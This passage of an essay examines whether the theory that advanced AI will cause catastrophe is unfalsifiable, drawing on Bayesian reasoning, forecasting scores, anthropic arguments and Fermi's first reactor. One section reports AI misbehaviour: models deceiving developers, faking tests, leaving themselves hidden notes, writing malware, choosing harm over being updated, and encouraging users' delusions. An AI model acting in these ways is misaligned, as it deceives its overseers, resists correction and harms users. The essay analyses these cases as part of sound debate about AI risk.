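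A former MIRI researcher told Barnett that his summary was good enough, but that many of the claims in it could change completely and the outcome would still be bad. Another commenter said that Soares's case for a probability of catastrophe above 80% doesn't depend on all the steps. If several separate routes lead to catastrophe, the total probability can be higher than that of any single route. Defenders would still need to describe those routes and estimate how likely each is, and the commenter didn't know what Soares's routes were. Confident optimists who put the risk at 0.1% also need strong grounds for that figure.

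### Conservation of expected evidence

Turner also replied to Barnett, and relied on a rule that Yudkowsky had explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. According to this rule, a person's credence before an observation must equal the average of her possible credences after it, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Here H is the theory, E is the observation, and P(H | E) is the credence in H after observing E.

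The earlier example of ten measures of AI progress follows the rule. The observer began with a credence of 67% in the gradual view, and her numbers imply an 80% chance of seeing no trend break. Her credence would rise to 75% if she saw none and fall to 33% if she saw at least one. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 67% she started with, so she could not have a chance of becoming more confident without a risk of becoming less confident.

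Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with witch trials. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Friedrich Spee, a priest, heard the confessions of many accused women, so he could see that accusers would take anything a woman did as proof.

Turner argued that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident in their theory, so they must have observed something that was more likely if the theory was true. Different observations could therefore have made them less confident. He concluded that the theory had been falsifiable the whole time, although in his experience people sympathetic to MIRI denied this. If the theory predicts nothing about the present, the success of language models shouldn't change anyone's confidence in it.

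The rule also limits how much confidence can rise or fall. Suppose a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% sees something she thought 90% likely and moves to 82%. If it had not happened, she would have had to move down to 62%. So someone who says recent events have made them more worried should be able to describe other events that would have made them less worried.

People can also change their minds without observing anything new. A commenter pointed out to Turner that a mathematician may work something out from one day to the next without any new observations. Turner agreed, and said this was why he had written about "empirical" evidence. Bayes' rule, in its usual form, assumes that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs, but nobody does. A researcher might become more pessimistic by finding a flaw in each safety method that others propose. A participant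 in the 2026 discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay said that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to work out in advance whether to expect it.

But someone who expects further thought to make her more pessimistic should already be more pessimistic now. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* considers whether Yudkowsky broke this rule when he criticised forecasts that compare the computing power of brains and AI. He said that anyone who knew the details of both would see how futile the comparison was. His claim can fit the rule if almost any detail would weaken the comparison a little while a rare one would strengthen it a lot. The post questions whether this is true of Yudkowsky's example, because the details might show that brains and AI are alike in the ways that matter.

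One commenter on MIRI's post did draw predictions from the experiences that had changed their mind, including that researchers would still have no clear theory of how to make AI do what people intend. This forecast could have failed, so it partly answers Barnett's complaint. But Barnett and colleagues don't expect such a theory either. They say that language models became more controllable because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, without any key discovery. Since the two sides nearly share the forecast, its success would do little to help people choose between them.

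If Turner is right, MIRI's theory had observable consequences, so it isn't "unfalsifiable". Barnett could still complain that its supporters hadn't stated them clearly enough beforehand.

### Misbehaviour by current AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some early evidence. In an online supplement to their book, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help people and one with stranger drives could behave equally well in ordinary use. To tell them apart, people have to look at unusual situations. They list six worrying cases:

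- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said that the final version behaved roughly like other models in use.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted it out.
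- Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, which they contrast with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. They discuss the delusions at length because chatbots readily explain that it is harmful to encourage a delusion, and then encourage one anyway. They see this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without behaving that way.

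Barnett and colleagues judged that these cases look human, and so fit a "human drives" theory better. They point out that Hitler was a real person, and add that such behaviour is rare.

S.K.'s LessWrong reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives examples that look less human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok played Hitler after its instructions had only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and almost no ordinary person would respond that way. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe some odder cases outside their six. In one, a Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them.

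Human-like behaviour may be a poor test of whether a model's motives are human-like. Developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that this plausibly gives the models many human-like ways of representing the world, so their motives need not be alien. But a model with alien motives would have learned from the same writing, so it might still blackmail and flatter in recognisably human ways.

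For the six cases to count as a successful prediction, each side would have had to say in advance which failures it expected and how often. Someone who thinks it is easy to make AIs nice should have predicted that failures would become rare after safety training, even in unfamiliar situations. A believer in human drives should have predicted that models would misbehave mostly where people would, such as when threatened or when they could gain by cheating. A believer in alien drives should have predicted failures that no human motive explains and that return in new forms after developers train them away. They would also have needed to agree on which models and tests to count. Yudkowsky and Soares chose their cases afterwards from an enormous number of conversations and experiments, and even systems that nearly always behaved well would produce six bad examples.

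Controlled experiments can distinguish the theories better. In one test, researchers gave a model a chance to trade on inside information and varied its instructions. The model almost never made the trade when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* takes this result to confirm its earlier explanation that models misbehave in such tests because they are unsure what people want. A strong drive to make money by any means should have been harder to override with an instruction, although a model hiding such a drive might also have obeyed.

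Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour much less weight than bad behaviour. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train them to seem friendly. Some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful, which seems to count in their favour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* that models with many brittle substitutes for harmlessness would resist too. That may be so, but by Yudkowsky's own rule, if bad behaviour in unusual situations makes alien drives more probable, good behaviour in the same situations must make them less probable, if only slightly.

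The two sides also disagree about what the theory predicts for ordinary use. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AIs to plot against humanity, and that by late 2025 people had rarely if ever caught one doing so. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. A forecast written beforehand, giving the expected rate of plotting at each level of ability, would have settled whether the theory predicts plotting by current models.

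Even a clear answer about AI's drives would reveal little about how abruptly AI's effects will change. To support the threshold view, its defenders would need to predict something about abruptness, for example that a modest improvement in a model's general ability will suddenly let it do many kinds of work it could not do before.

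## The view that matching predictions leave credence where it was

After discussing their disagreement with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo posted a summary of his position. He argued that if two theories predict the same things until some time T, nothing that happens before T can favor either of them. Someone who preferred one theory at the start should prefer it just as strongly at T, because only her prior and the arguments she has heard can give her a reason to prefer one over the other. They were arguing about whether AI will kill everyone, but the principle applies equally to the gradual and threshold views.

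This view follows from Bayes' rule. When both theories give an observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds between them don't change. Suppose one observer starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the gradual view and another with odds of 1 to 2. After fifty observations that both views predicted equally well, both observers will still have their original odds, and neither can cite the fifty successes as evidence for the view they favor.

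### Falsifiability as a relation between theories

Kokotajlo, unlike Popper, called falsifiability a symmetric relation between two theories. In Kokotajlo's usage, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying it makes the same predictions as some rival, so the rival is unfalsifiable too. He thinks people who reject MIRI's theory as unfalsifiable should instead say that they find it less likely for other reasons, and that they expect to keep thinking so because no early evidence will change their minds. He considers the lack of early tests bad luck for humanity but not evidence against the theory.

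On this view, how much a successful prediction supports a theory depends heavily on which rival theory it is compared with. A participant in a similar discussion used the example of a cartoon dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the dog will die can also predict that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. Those forecasts test the warning against the theory that the fire will go out, but not against the theory that the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog.

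Kokotajlo complained that MIRI's critics had switched from one kind of rival view to the other. He said that MIRI predicted very capable AI was coming and would kill everyone, and that the critics at first denied both claims. In his account, they accepted the first claim as evidence for it built up, then dismissed the second as unfalsifiable.

A forecast shared by two theories can still support them, provided that somebody seriously held a third theory that contradicted it. Suppose that years ago someone gave a 50% chance to AI never becoming very capable, 40% to its becoming capable and harmless, and 10% to its becoming capable and catastrophic. Later progress rules out the first possibility and fits the other two equally well. That person should now give 80% to the harmless outcome and 20% to the catastrophic one. The odds between those two are still 4 to 1, as Kokotajlo's principle requires,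 but the credence in catastrophe has doubled.

Martin Randall, another participant, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. A return tomorrow would refute the second theory, but no number of days without one would refute either. A threshold view whose defenders give no date resembles the first theory.

Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a return some day must give at least a little probability to its happening tomorrow, while the other theory gives almost none. Each day without a return is slightly more likely on the other theory, so it counts slightly against the theory that predicts a return, and enough such days nearly refute it. Kokotajlo added that single observations rarely refute a theory in practice, and that evidence usually builds up through many small and medium-sized changes in credence.

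Randall thought the dispute was about a definition. He preferred the ordinary one, which is close to Popper's, and would call two theories that make the same predictions "indistinguishable". Barnett had used the word in the ordinary way, so Randall thought it unfair to accuse him of misusing it. Randall also listed claims from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI can make money and can prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought these claims had held up very well but that nobody could have refuted them, because a claim that something can happen has no deadline.

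Kokotajlo's reply is more useful on credence than Randall's objection, but accepting it means giving up part of his case. If each quiet day is slight evidence against a threshold, the two views don't make exactly the same predictions, so the odds between them should slowly change. Randall's preference for theories that take risks also has a counterpart in Bayes' rule. A theory on which the sky is equally likely to be green or not green assigns 50% to whatever people see. If a rival predicted the right answer with certainty, the odds would shift in its favour by a factor of two. Bayes' rule therefore penalises a vague theory in proportion to the probability it assigned to things that didn't happen, but not relative to a rival that was equally vague.

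Kokotajlo accepted part of Barnett's complaint, but applied it to people. Fortune-tellers and pundits often avoid predictions that differ from what their audience already expects. Good forecasters look for disagreements with others and bet on them. Someone deciding whom to trust should ask whether MIRI's researchers avoid commitments more than the other people she might trust. Kokotajlo thought they do better than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who worry about AI. He also thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

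Like a poor forecasting record, a reluctance to bet matters mainly to people who rely on Yudkowsky's judgment instead of assessing his arguments themselves.

### What a quiet stretch shows

How much a quiet period counts against a threshold depends on where the threshold might have been. Suppose someone divides the growth of AI's abilities into 100 equal steps. She gives half her credence to a threshold view on which AI is equally likely to cross the threshold at any of the steps, and half to a gradual view on which there is no threshold. (These numbers are also invented.)

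The threshold view implied a 50% chance of seeing nothing in the first 50 steps, and the gradual view implied a 100% chance. After 50 quiet steps, the odds of the threshold view against the gradual view therefore fall from even to 1 to 2, and her credence in the threshold view falls to 1/3. The threshold view implied only a 10% chance of 90 quiet steps, so after that many the odds are 1 to 10 and her credence is 1/11.

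As her credence in the threshold view falls, she has more reason to worry about the next ten steps. At the start, the chance of crossing the threshold in those steps is half of 10%, or 5%. After 50 quiet steps, any threshold must lie in the remaining 50, so the next ten have a one in five chance of including it. A fifth of her remaining credence of 1/3 is about 6.7%. After 90, any threshold must lie in the last ten steps, so the chance is her whole remaining credence of 1/11, or about 9.1%.

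Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general case. Their main example is a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and, if it is there, is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. If L is the initial chance that the thing exists to be found, n the number of places it could be and i the number already searched, then:

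chance that it is in one of the remaining places = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

chance that it is in the very next place = L / (n − iL)

With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. After seven empty drawers, the first has fallen from 80% to 33% and the second has risen from 10% to 33%. Many of those who tried the puzzle thought the chance that the letter was in the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty.

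Falk and colleagues also discuss a case from a Graham Greene novel, in which six party guests take turns pulling crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. If the chance that there is a bomb at all is 50%, the first guest has a 1 in 12 risk of setting it off. After five guests have pulled safely, there is probably no bomb, but the last guest's risk has risen to 1 in 7.

After a quiet record, the threshold view can have lost most of its credence even though the next step has become more dangerous. Two people who each notice only one of these results can therefore form opposite impressions without either making a mistake. Both results depend on assuming that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a limited range.

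Suppose she thinks AI can cross the threshold only between steps 80 and 100, perhaps because it must first be able to do most of its own research. On both views, the first 80 steps are now certain to be quiet, so observing them leaves her credence at 50%. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between steps 80 and 100, only ten more quiet steps lower her credence to 1/3, a drop that took 50 steps in the first version.

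In another version, every step has the same 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and there is no last step by which the crossing must happen. Each step without a crossing is then evidence against the threshold view, but the chance of crossing at the next step if that view is true stays at 1%, so the near-term risk also falls. The table below compares the three versions.

| Where the threshold might lie | Probability | At the start | After 50 quiet steps | After 80 | After 90 |
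|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over steps 1–100 | Threshold view is true | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9.1% |
| | Crossing in next ten steps | 5% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Only between steps 80 and 100 | Threshold view is true | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| | Crossing in next ten steps | 0% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 1% chance at each step, with no limit | Threshold view is true | 50% | 38% | 31% | 29% |
| | Crossing in next ten steps | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

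A forecasting method described by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is closest to the last version. It treats time, researchers' work and computing power as a series of trials that might have produced artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds) but have so far failed. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from repeated trials. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which is about 1.9% after 50 failures and 1.1% after 90. The estimate falls because the rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Critics of gradualism reject this assumption when they say that earlier AI systems were too weak to cross the threshold.

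Yudkowsky's arguments imply a fairly late threshold. An AI can't deceive its operators or improve itself explosively until it is good at the relevant kinds of thinking, so the years in which AI could barely write a paragraph are not evidence against him. This defence is legitimate if he can say roughly which abilities mark the start of the dangerous range. Otherwise, a defender can always say that the range starts later.

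Suppose someone predicts that the threshold will come within the next 20 steps and, when nothing happens, predicts that it will come within the 20 after that. If she meant the first prediction literally, the quiet steps refuted it. If she believed the threshold could be anywhere in the 100 steps, she should have said so, and her credence should have fallen from 50% to 44% after the first 20. Either way, she can't dismiss the quiet steps just because her latest prediction starts after them.

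Measuring progress in steps also hides the fact that nobody knows how many steps AI has taken. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether today's systems are at step 40 or step 85. On the version with a late threshold, the person who believes step 40 would expect no danger in the next ten steps, while the person who believes step 85 would expect a great deal. Smooth benchmark scores wouldn't settle this, because both people expect scores to rise smoothly at either step.

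### Scoring events that the two sides rate differently

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano wanted to find questions to which their views assigned different probabilities. He proposed grouping several surprising events together. If Yudkowsky gave each one a 20% chance and Christiano gave it 5%, they could take five and see whether any happened. If none did, the odds would move towards Christiano's view by a factor of about 2.4.

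He later gave a closer example, after he had put a 4% chance on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He imagined eight questions of this kind, with himself at 4% on each and Yudkowsky at 12%. (On the actual Olympiad question, Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16%.) If the events are independent, the likelihood ratios are:

no event happens: (0.96 / 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.0 towards the 4% view

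exactly one happens: (0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6 towards the 12% view

Each event that fails to happen moves the odds towards Christiano by only about 9%, because Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely. Each event that happens moves them towards Yudkowsky by a factor of three. If one event in eight happens, the seven that don't reduce that factor by nearly half. If two happened, the odds would move towards him by a factor of about 5.3 overall.

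The test is fair but weak. If Christiano's 4% is right, there is about a 72% chance that none of the events happens, a 24% chance that one does, and a 4% chance of two or more. If Yudkowsky's 12% is right, those chances are about 36%, 39% and 25%. So even if Yudkowsky is right, the result will favor Christiano more than a third of the time. To move the odds by a factor of 20, they would need an average of about 75 such questions if Christiano is right, and about 55 if Yudkowsky is.

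The questions also provide less evidence if they are not independent. Eight questions about whether language models will suddenly improve might all depend on one discovery. In the extreme case, where all eight events happen or none does, seeing none of them happen would move the odds by only 9%, the same as for a single question.

Scoring in this way doesn't favor a false theory on average. Suppose one theory gives the correct probability for every possible result. To find the average likelihood ratio for a false rival, divide the rival's probability for each result by the true theory's, and weight the answer by how often that result occurs. How often it occurs is just the true theory's probability, so that cancels:

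sum of P(result | true) × [P(result | false) / P(result | true)] = sum of P(result | false) = 1

A ratio of 1 means no change, so the false theory gains nothing on average. It usually loses a little and occasionally gains a lot by luck. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favor of the false theory is at most 1 in 20, however many questions people score and whenever they stop. If neither theory has the right probabilities, scores over many questions will tend to favor the one whose probabilities are closer.

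A raw accuracy record, meaning the share of someone's forecasts that came true, offers no such protection. In Christiano's example, both men think each of the eight events probably won't happen. If just one does, both have the same record of seven right out of eight. But the likelihood ratio has moved towards Yudkowsky, because it depends on how probable each man thought the events were.

People can also build good accuracy records by choosing easy questions. Suppose a supporter of the gradual view publishes 100 forecasts. On 95 of them, a supporter of the threshold view would have given the same probabilities, and all 95 come true. The other five are about surprising events, to which the gradual view's supporter gives 4% each and the threshold view's supporter would have given 12%. Two of the five happen. The gradual view's supporter has been right 98 times out of 100, but the results favor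 the threshold view by a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1. If the threshold view's supporter published nothing, an onlooker who counts correct forecasts will see an excellent record on one side and none on the other.

Scoring the same 100 forecasts with a proper scoring rule avoids this. Under a logarithmic rule, both people get the same score on the 95 shared forecasts, so the difference between their totals, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, depends only on the five questions on which they disagreed. But this comparison requires finding out what the second person would have said, so Kokotajlo's principle does not justify staying silent about events to which the two views assign different probabilities.

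### Scores that only survivors can read

The argument that likelihood ratios are fair on average counts every possible result, including those that leave nobody to read the score. This matters for a threshold view on which crossing the threshold kills everyone. (If people would survive the crossing, they could observe it and give the threshold view its credit.)

We can picture the first version of the threshold example as 200 worlds. In 100 of them there is no threshold, and each of the other 100 has one at a different step, where crossing it kills everybody. By the end of step 50, everybody in 50 worlds has died. People in the remaining 150 have all seen 50 quiet steps, and they all calculate a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 for the gradual view, including those in the 50 worlds that still have a threshold ahead. Nobody in any world ever sees a score that favors the threshold view.

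By step 95 the ratio is 20 to 1, and only five of the 100 threshold worlds are left. This is consistent with the limit that a false theory can do this well at most 1 time in 20. But everyone still alive in those five worlds has seen strongly misleading evidence, and the people who would have seen the opposite evidence are dead.

In one sense, critics of the demand for predictions are right that the record favors one side. If only a catastrophe could strongly support the threshold view, its supporters can never build up a good record, even if they are correct. Survivors can still learn from what they see, though. Of the 150 worlds left at step 50, 50 have a threshold ahead, so people in the surviving worlds are correct to have a credence of 1/3 that a threshold lies ahead.

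Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should correct for the histories they could not have observed. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In their simplest example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories with survivors, only 1 in 11 contains an eruption, because (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people who rely on the historical record underestimate such risks. For disasters that nobody could survive, they wrote that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

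Other writers have applied the idea to predictions of doom. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers people who dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of the end of the world all failed. It argues that people can only observe failed predictions of this kind, so doomsday preachers may still be good forecasters. *we live in the luckiest timeline* similarly argues that surviving the Cold War and COVID is almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

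In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that if the true rate of eruptions were known to be 50%, survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than that rate implies. But survivors don't know the rate, and their survival is evidence that it is low. Over ten periods, humanity is about 170 times as likely to survive if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. In Thomas's analysis, this effect exactly cancels the one that worried Ćirković and colleagues, so the rate in a long enough historical record is a good estimate of the true rate.

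He compares the problem to tossing a coin while watched by a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Someone who wants to know how often the coin lands heads should count the heads. Once she has, learning that the dog never barked gives her no further information, even though silence is more likely when there are few heads. One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made the same objection using the example of a tile that may change colour when a coin lands heads. The author replied that people can see either colour of tile, but they can't observe their own extinction.

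Thomas answers that reply by imagining a second observer, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth. She could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. If she finds that they survived and that eruptions were rare, she should conclude that the rate is low. An Earthling who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, so he should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have lived to see a different result.

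*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reaches a similar result for the Cold War. In its example, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving a Cold War in a dangerous kind of world and a 90% chance in a safer kind. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, survivors should put the odds that they live in the safer kind at 90 to 1. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, but the two main rules give the same answer here. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that the problem of selection is not specific to observers and can arise for any set of things.

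The critics have the stronger argument. A correction would require people in the 150 surviving worlds to raise their credence above 1/3, even though exactly 1/3 of those worlds have a threshold ahead. Some dispute remains about how the number of people in each possible world should affect one's credences, and Thomas acknowledges that this will make one step of his argument controversial.

Even without a correction, survival so far may say little about AI. Natural disasters such as eruptions may strike at a fairly steady rate, so a long quiet period is good evidence about the next period. But AI keeps becoming more capable, and if the threshold lies late, past years carried almost no risk on either view. Survivors can also learn from near misses. A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* pointed out that scientists know of few, if any, natural disasters that almost caused total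 extinction, which suggests that fatal ones are rare too. An AI system that suddenly gained dangerous abilities but failed to do lasting harm would also leave evidence, which could favor the threshold view.

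## Whether an outcome can be predicted without its path

Christiano's complaint assumes that anyone who knows how a process will end should also know something about how it gets there. Yudkowsky and his colleagues say this is often untrue. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, compared AI to spaceflight. People could tell from physics that somebody would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets could do five years later. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same claim in their 2025 book, quoted in *Book Review*: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." Barnett thought this reversed the usual pattern in forecasting, and that they had given no good reason for the exception.

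### Ends that are easy to predict

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* uses chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. A weak player would guess the same next move for the world champion Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because his best guess is the best move he can find himself. But he can still predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov wants to win and trusts that he is good enough to do it. A loss or a draw would count against that prediction. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but expects to arrive.

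One reader objected that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, although everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another replied that someone who knew the odds at every bumper could work out where the ball would finish. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, because one also has to know that he is trying to win. So an outcome can be predictable because somebody steers towards it, or because nearly every path happens to lead there.

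People who disagreed with Barnett gave examples from nature of outcomes that can be predicted without their paths. A chemist can often predict which stable compound a reaction will produce, though the short-lived substances formed along the way are hard even to observe. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has about a one in a quintillion chance of surviving for an hour, but nobody can predict when it will decay. Scientists can reasonably forecast the climate in 2100 even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead.

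Barnett replied that climate is an average and the weather on a given day is a single event, so the last example doesn't compare an endpoint with a path. A fair comparison would be between the climate in 2040 and in 2100, and he didn't think the later date was easier to predict. His opponent found a possible exception. If the Gulf Stream is almost certain to collapse by 2095, with even odds of collapsing by 2050, a forecaster can be over 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100 but only about 60% sure that it will still be flowing in 2040.

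### Predictions along the way

These examples show that an end can be more certain than the points before it, but someone who can predict the end may still be able to predict something earlier. The half-life that makes the atom almost certain to decay within an hour also implies that, of 1,000 such atoms, about 500 will be left after one minute and about 250 after two. Counting the atoms would therefore reveal a badly wrong estimate of the half-life within minutes.

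Another participant gave similar examples. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will be in the sky next month. If it isn't there, the forecast of an impact is probably wrong. People who predicted that COVID would infect millions within five months also had figures for the second month. To take invented numbers, if cases grow at a steady rate from 1,000 to 1 million in five months, they roughly quadruple every month and reach about 16,000 after two. Scientists who forecast the climate in 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070, and the participant would have been very suspicious of them if they didn't.

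The participant concluded from these cases that a correct theory of how something ends need not predict everything that happens earlier, but that it usually implies some theory-specific predictions, which follow from its mechanism and are less likely under a rival theory.

Claims that something is possible are one exception. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and guessed that people would too. He was right without knowing the steps in between, even though successful aircraft didn't have the birdlike wings of early designs. Barnett didn't object to claims of this type about AI. The claim he disputed, that the chance of catastrophe this century is above 80%, is much stronger and depends on a mechanism and a date.

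A reader who shared some of Yudkowsky's fears said that a correct theory might not predict when advanced AI will arrive, and that the predictable signs of disaster might appear only after the point of no return. The reader did predict that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs would probably come before any deadly one, but doubted that people would take the danger more seriously if this came true. The doubt seems justified, because people who expect gradual progress would make the same prediction.

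Bensinger's defence has another limit when applied to takeoff, because how abruptly AI's effects change is a fact about the path. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky expects progress to become choppier as superintelligence gets closer, which is a prediction about the path. If paths are hard to predict, Yudkowsky has a good excuse for not forecasting next year's models, but he also has less reason to be confident that there is a threshold.

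### Whether AI has a fixed end

Barnett agreed that some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Chemists can predict an equilibrium, he said, because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect one. He had seen no comparable argument that very capable AI would lead to one particular state almost regardless of how people developed it. Even if AI did lead to one such state, he would want more evidence that everyone would be dead in it.

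Barnett's opponents returned to chess. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but everybody knows it will win. Barnett asked why people and AI should be playing a game that only one of them can win, and why all the people would be on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning meant killing everyone or ending up with more resources. In chess, the rules settle all of this before the game starts. People also expect Stockfish to win because it has already won a huge number of games, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeoff.

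Yudkowsky and Soares's account of intelligence makes the comparison harder to use. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. As minds get better at predicting, they tend to reach the same answers, because there is only one world to predict. But equally skilled minds can steer towards different ends, as the generals of two opposing armies do. So we can't predict what an AI will bring about just from knowing that it is very capable.

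They fill this gap by arguing that an AI's preferences would almost certainly differ from ours "no matter how it was trained". People would probably not be the best means of getting whatever it wanted, and it could find other uses for what they need to live. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their comparisons. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, whichever numbers come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, whichever way each molecule goes. The prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing his goal, whereas the prediction about AI is supposed to hold for almost any goal.

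If that argument is right, it supplies the fixed end that Barnett asked for. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, the way a lottery draws its numbers. Barnett and colleagues think that training gives developers a good deal of control over those goals. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. Quirk also objects that the comparisons with physics suggest the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a case where a death was easy to predict but didn't happen. Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972.

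### The first nuclear reactor

Christiano had written that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. When he and Yudkowsky discussed this, Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's group built in 1942. Yudkowsky said that before the pile became critical, meaning able to sustain a chain reaction, there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier."

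When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, as the Nuclear Museum explains. If k is 0.999, a population of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to 999 in the next generation, and after 10,000 generations it has almost certainly died out. If k is 1.001, the same population grows to about 22 million after 10,000 generations.

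A pile below the threshold still contains some neutrons, because uranium emits a few without any outside help. If it emits s neutrons in each generation, the total settles at:

s + sk + sk² + … = s / (1 − k)

This is ten times s when k is 0.9, 100 times s when k is 0.99, and 1,000 times s when k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the total grows without limit. An experimenter can therefore measure how close a pile is to the threshold before the pile reaches it.

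*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the group did this. Every night they put an indium foil, which becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, as close as possible to the centre of the pile. The next morning they measured its activity, A. If k would be exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, A should grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A should stay constant. If k would be above 1, R²/A should fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the critical size.

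The table gives some of Fermi's readings. The last column shows where a straight line through each value of R²/A and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Line reaches zero at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

When the pile was half built, this simple method already gave layer 49 as the estimated critical size. By layer 54 the estimate was layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical size. The group added a 57th layer and stopped. Someone who looked only at A would have seen it grow faster and faster, with no obvious sign of where the threshold was.

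The readings also corrected the group's earlier estimates. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, reports that the pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Earlier experiments had slightly underestimated the multiplication factor, by about 0.003 or 0.004 according to Fermi.

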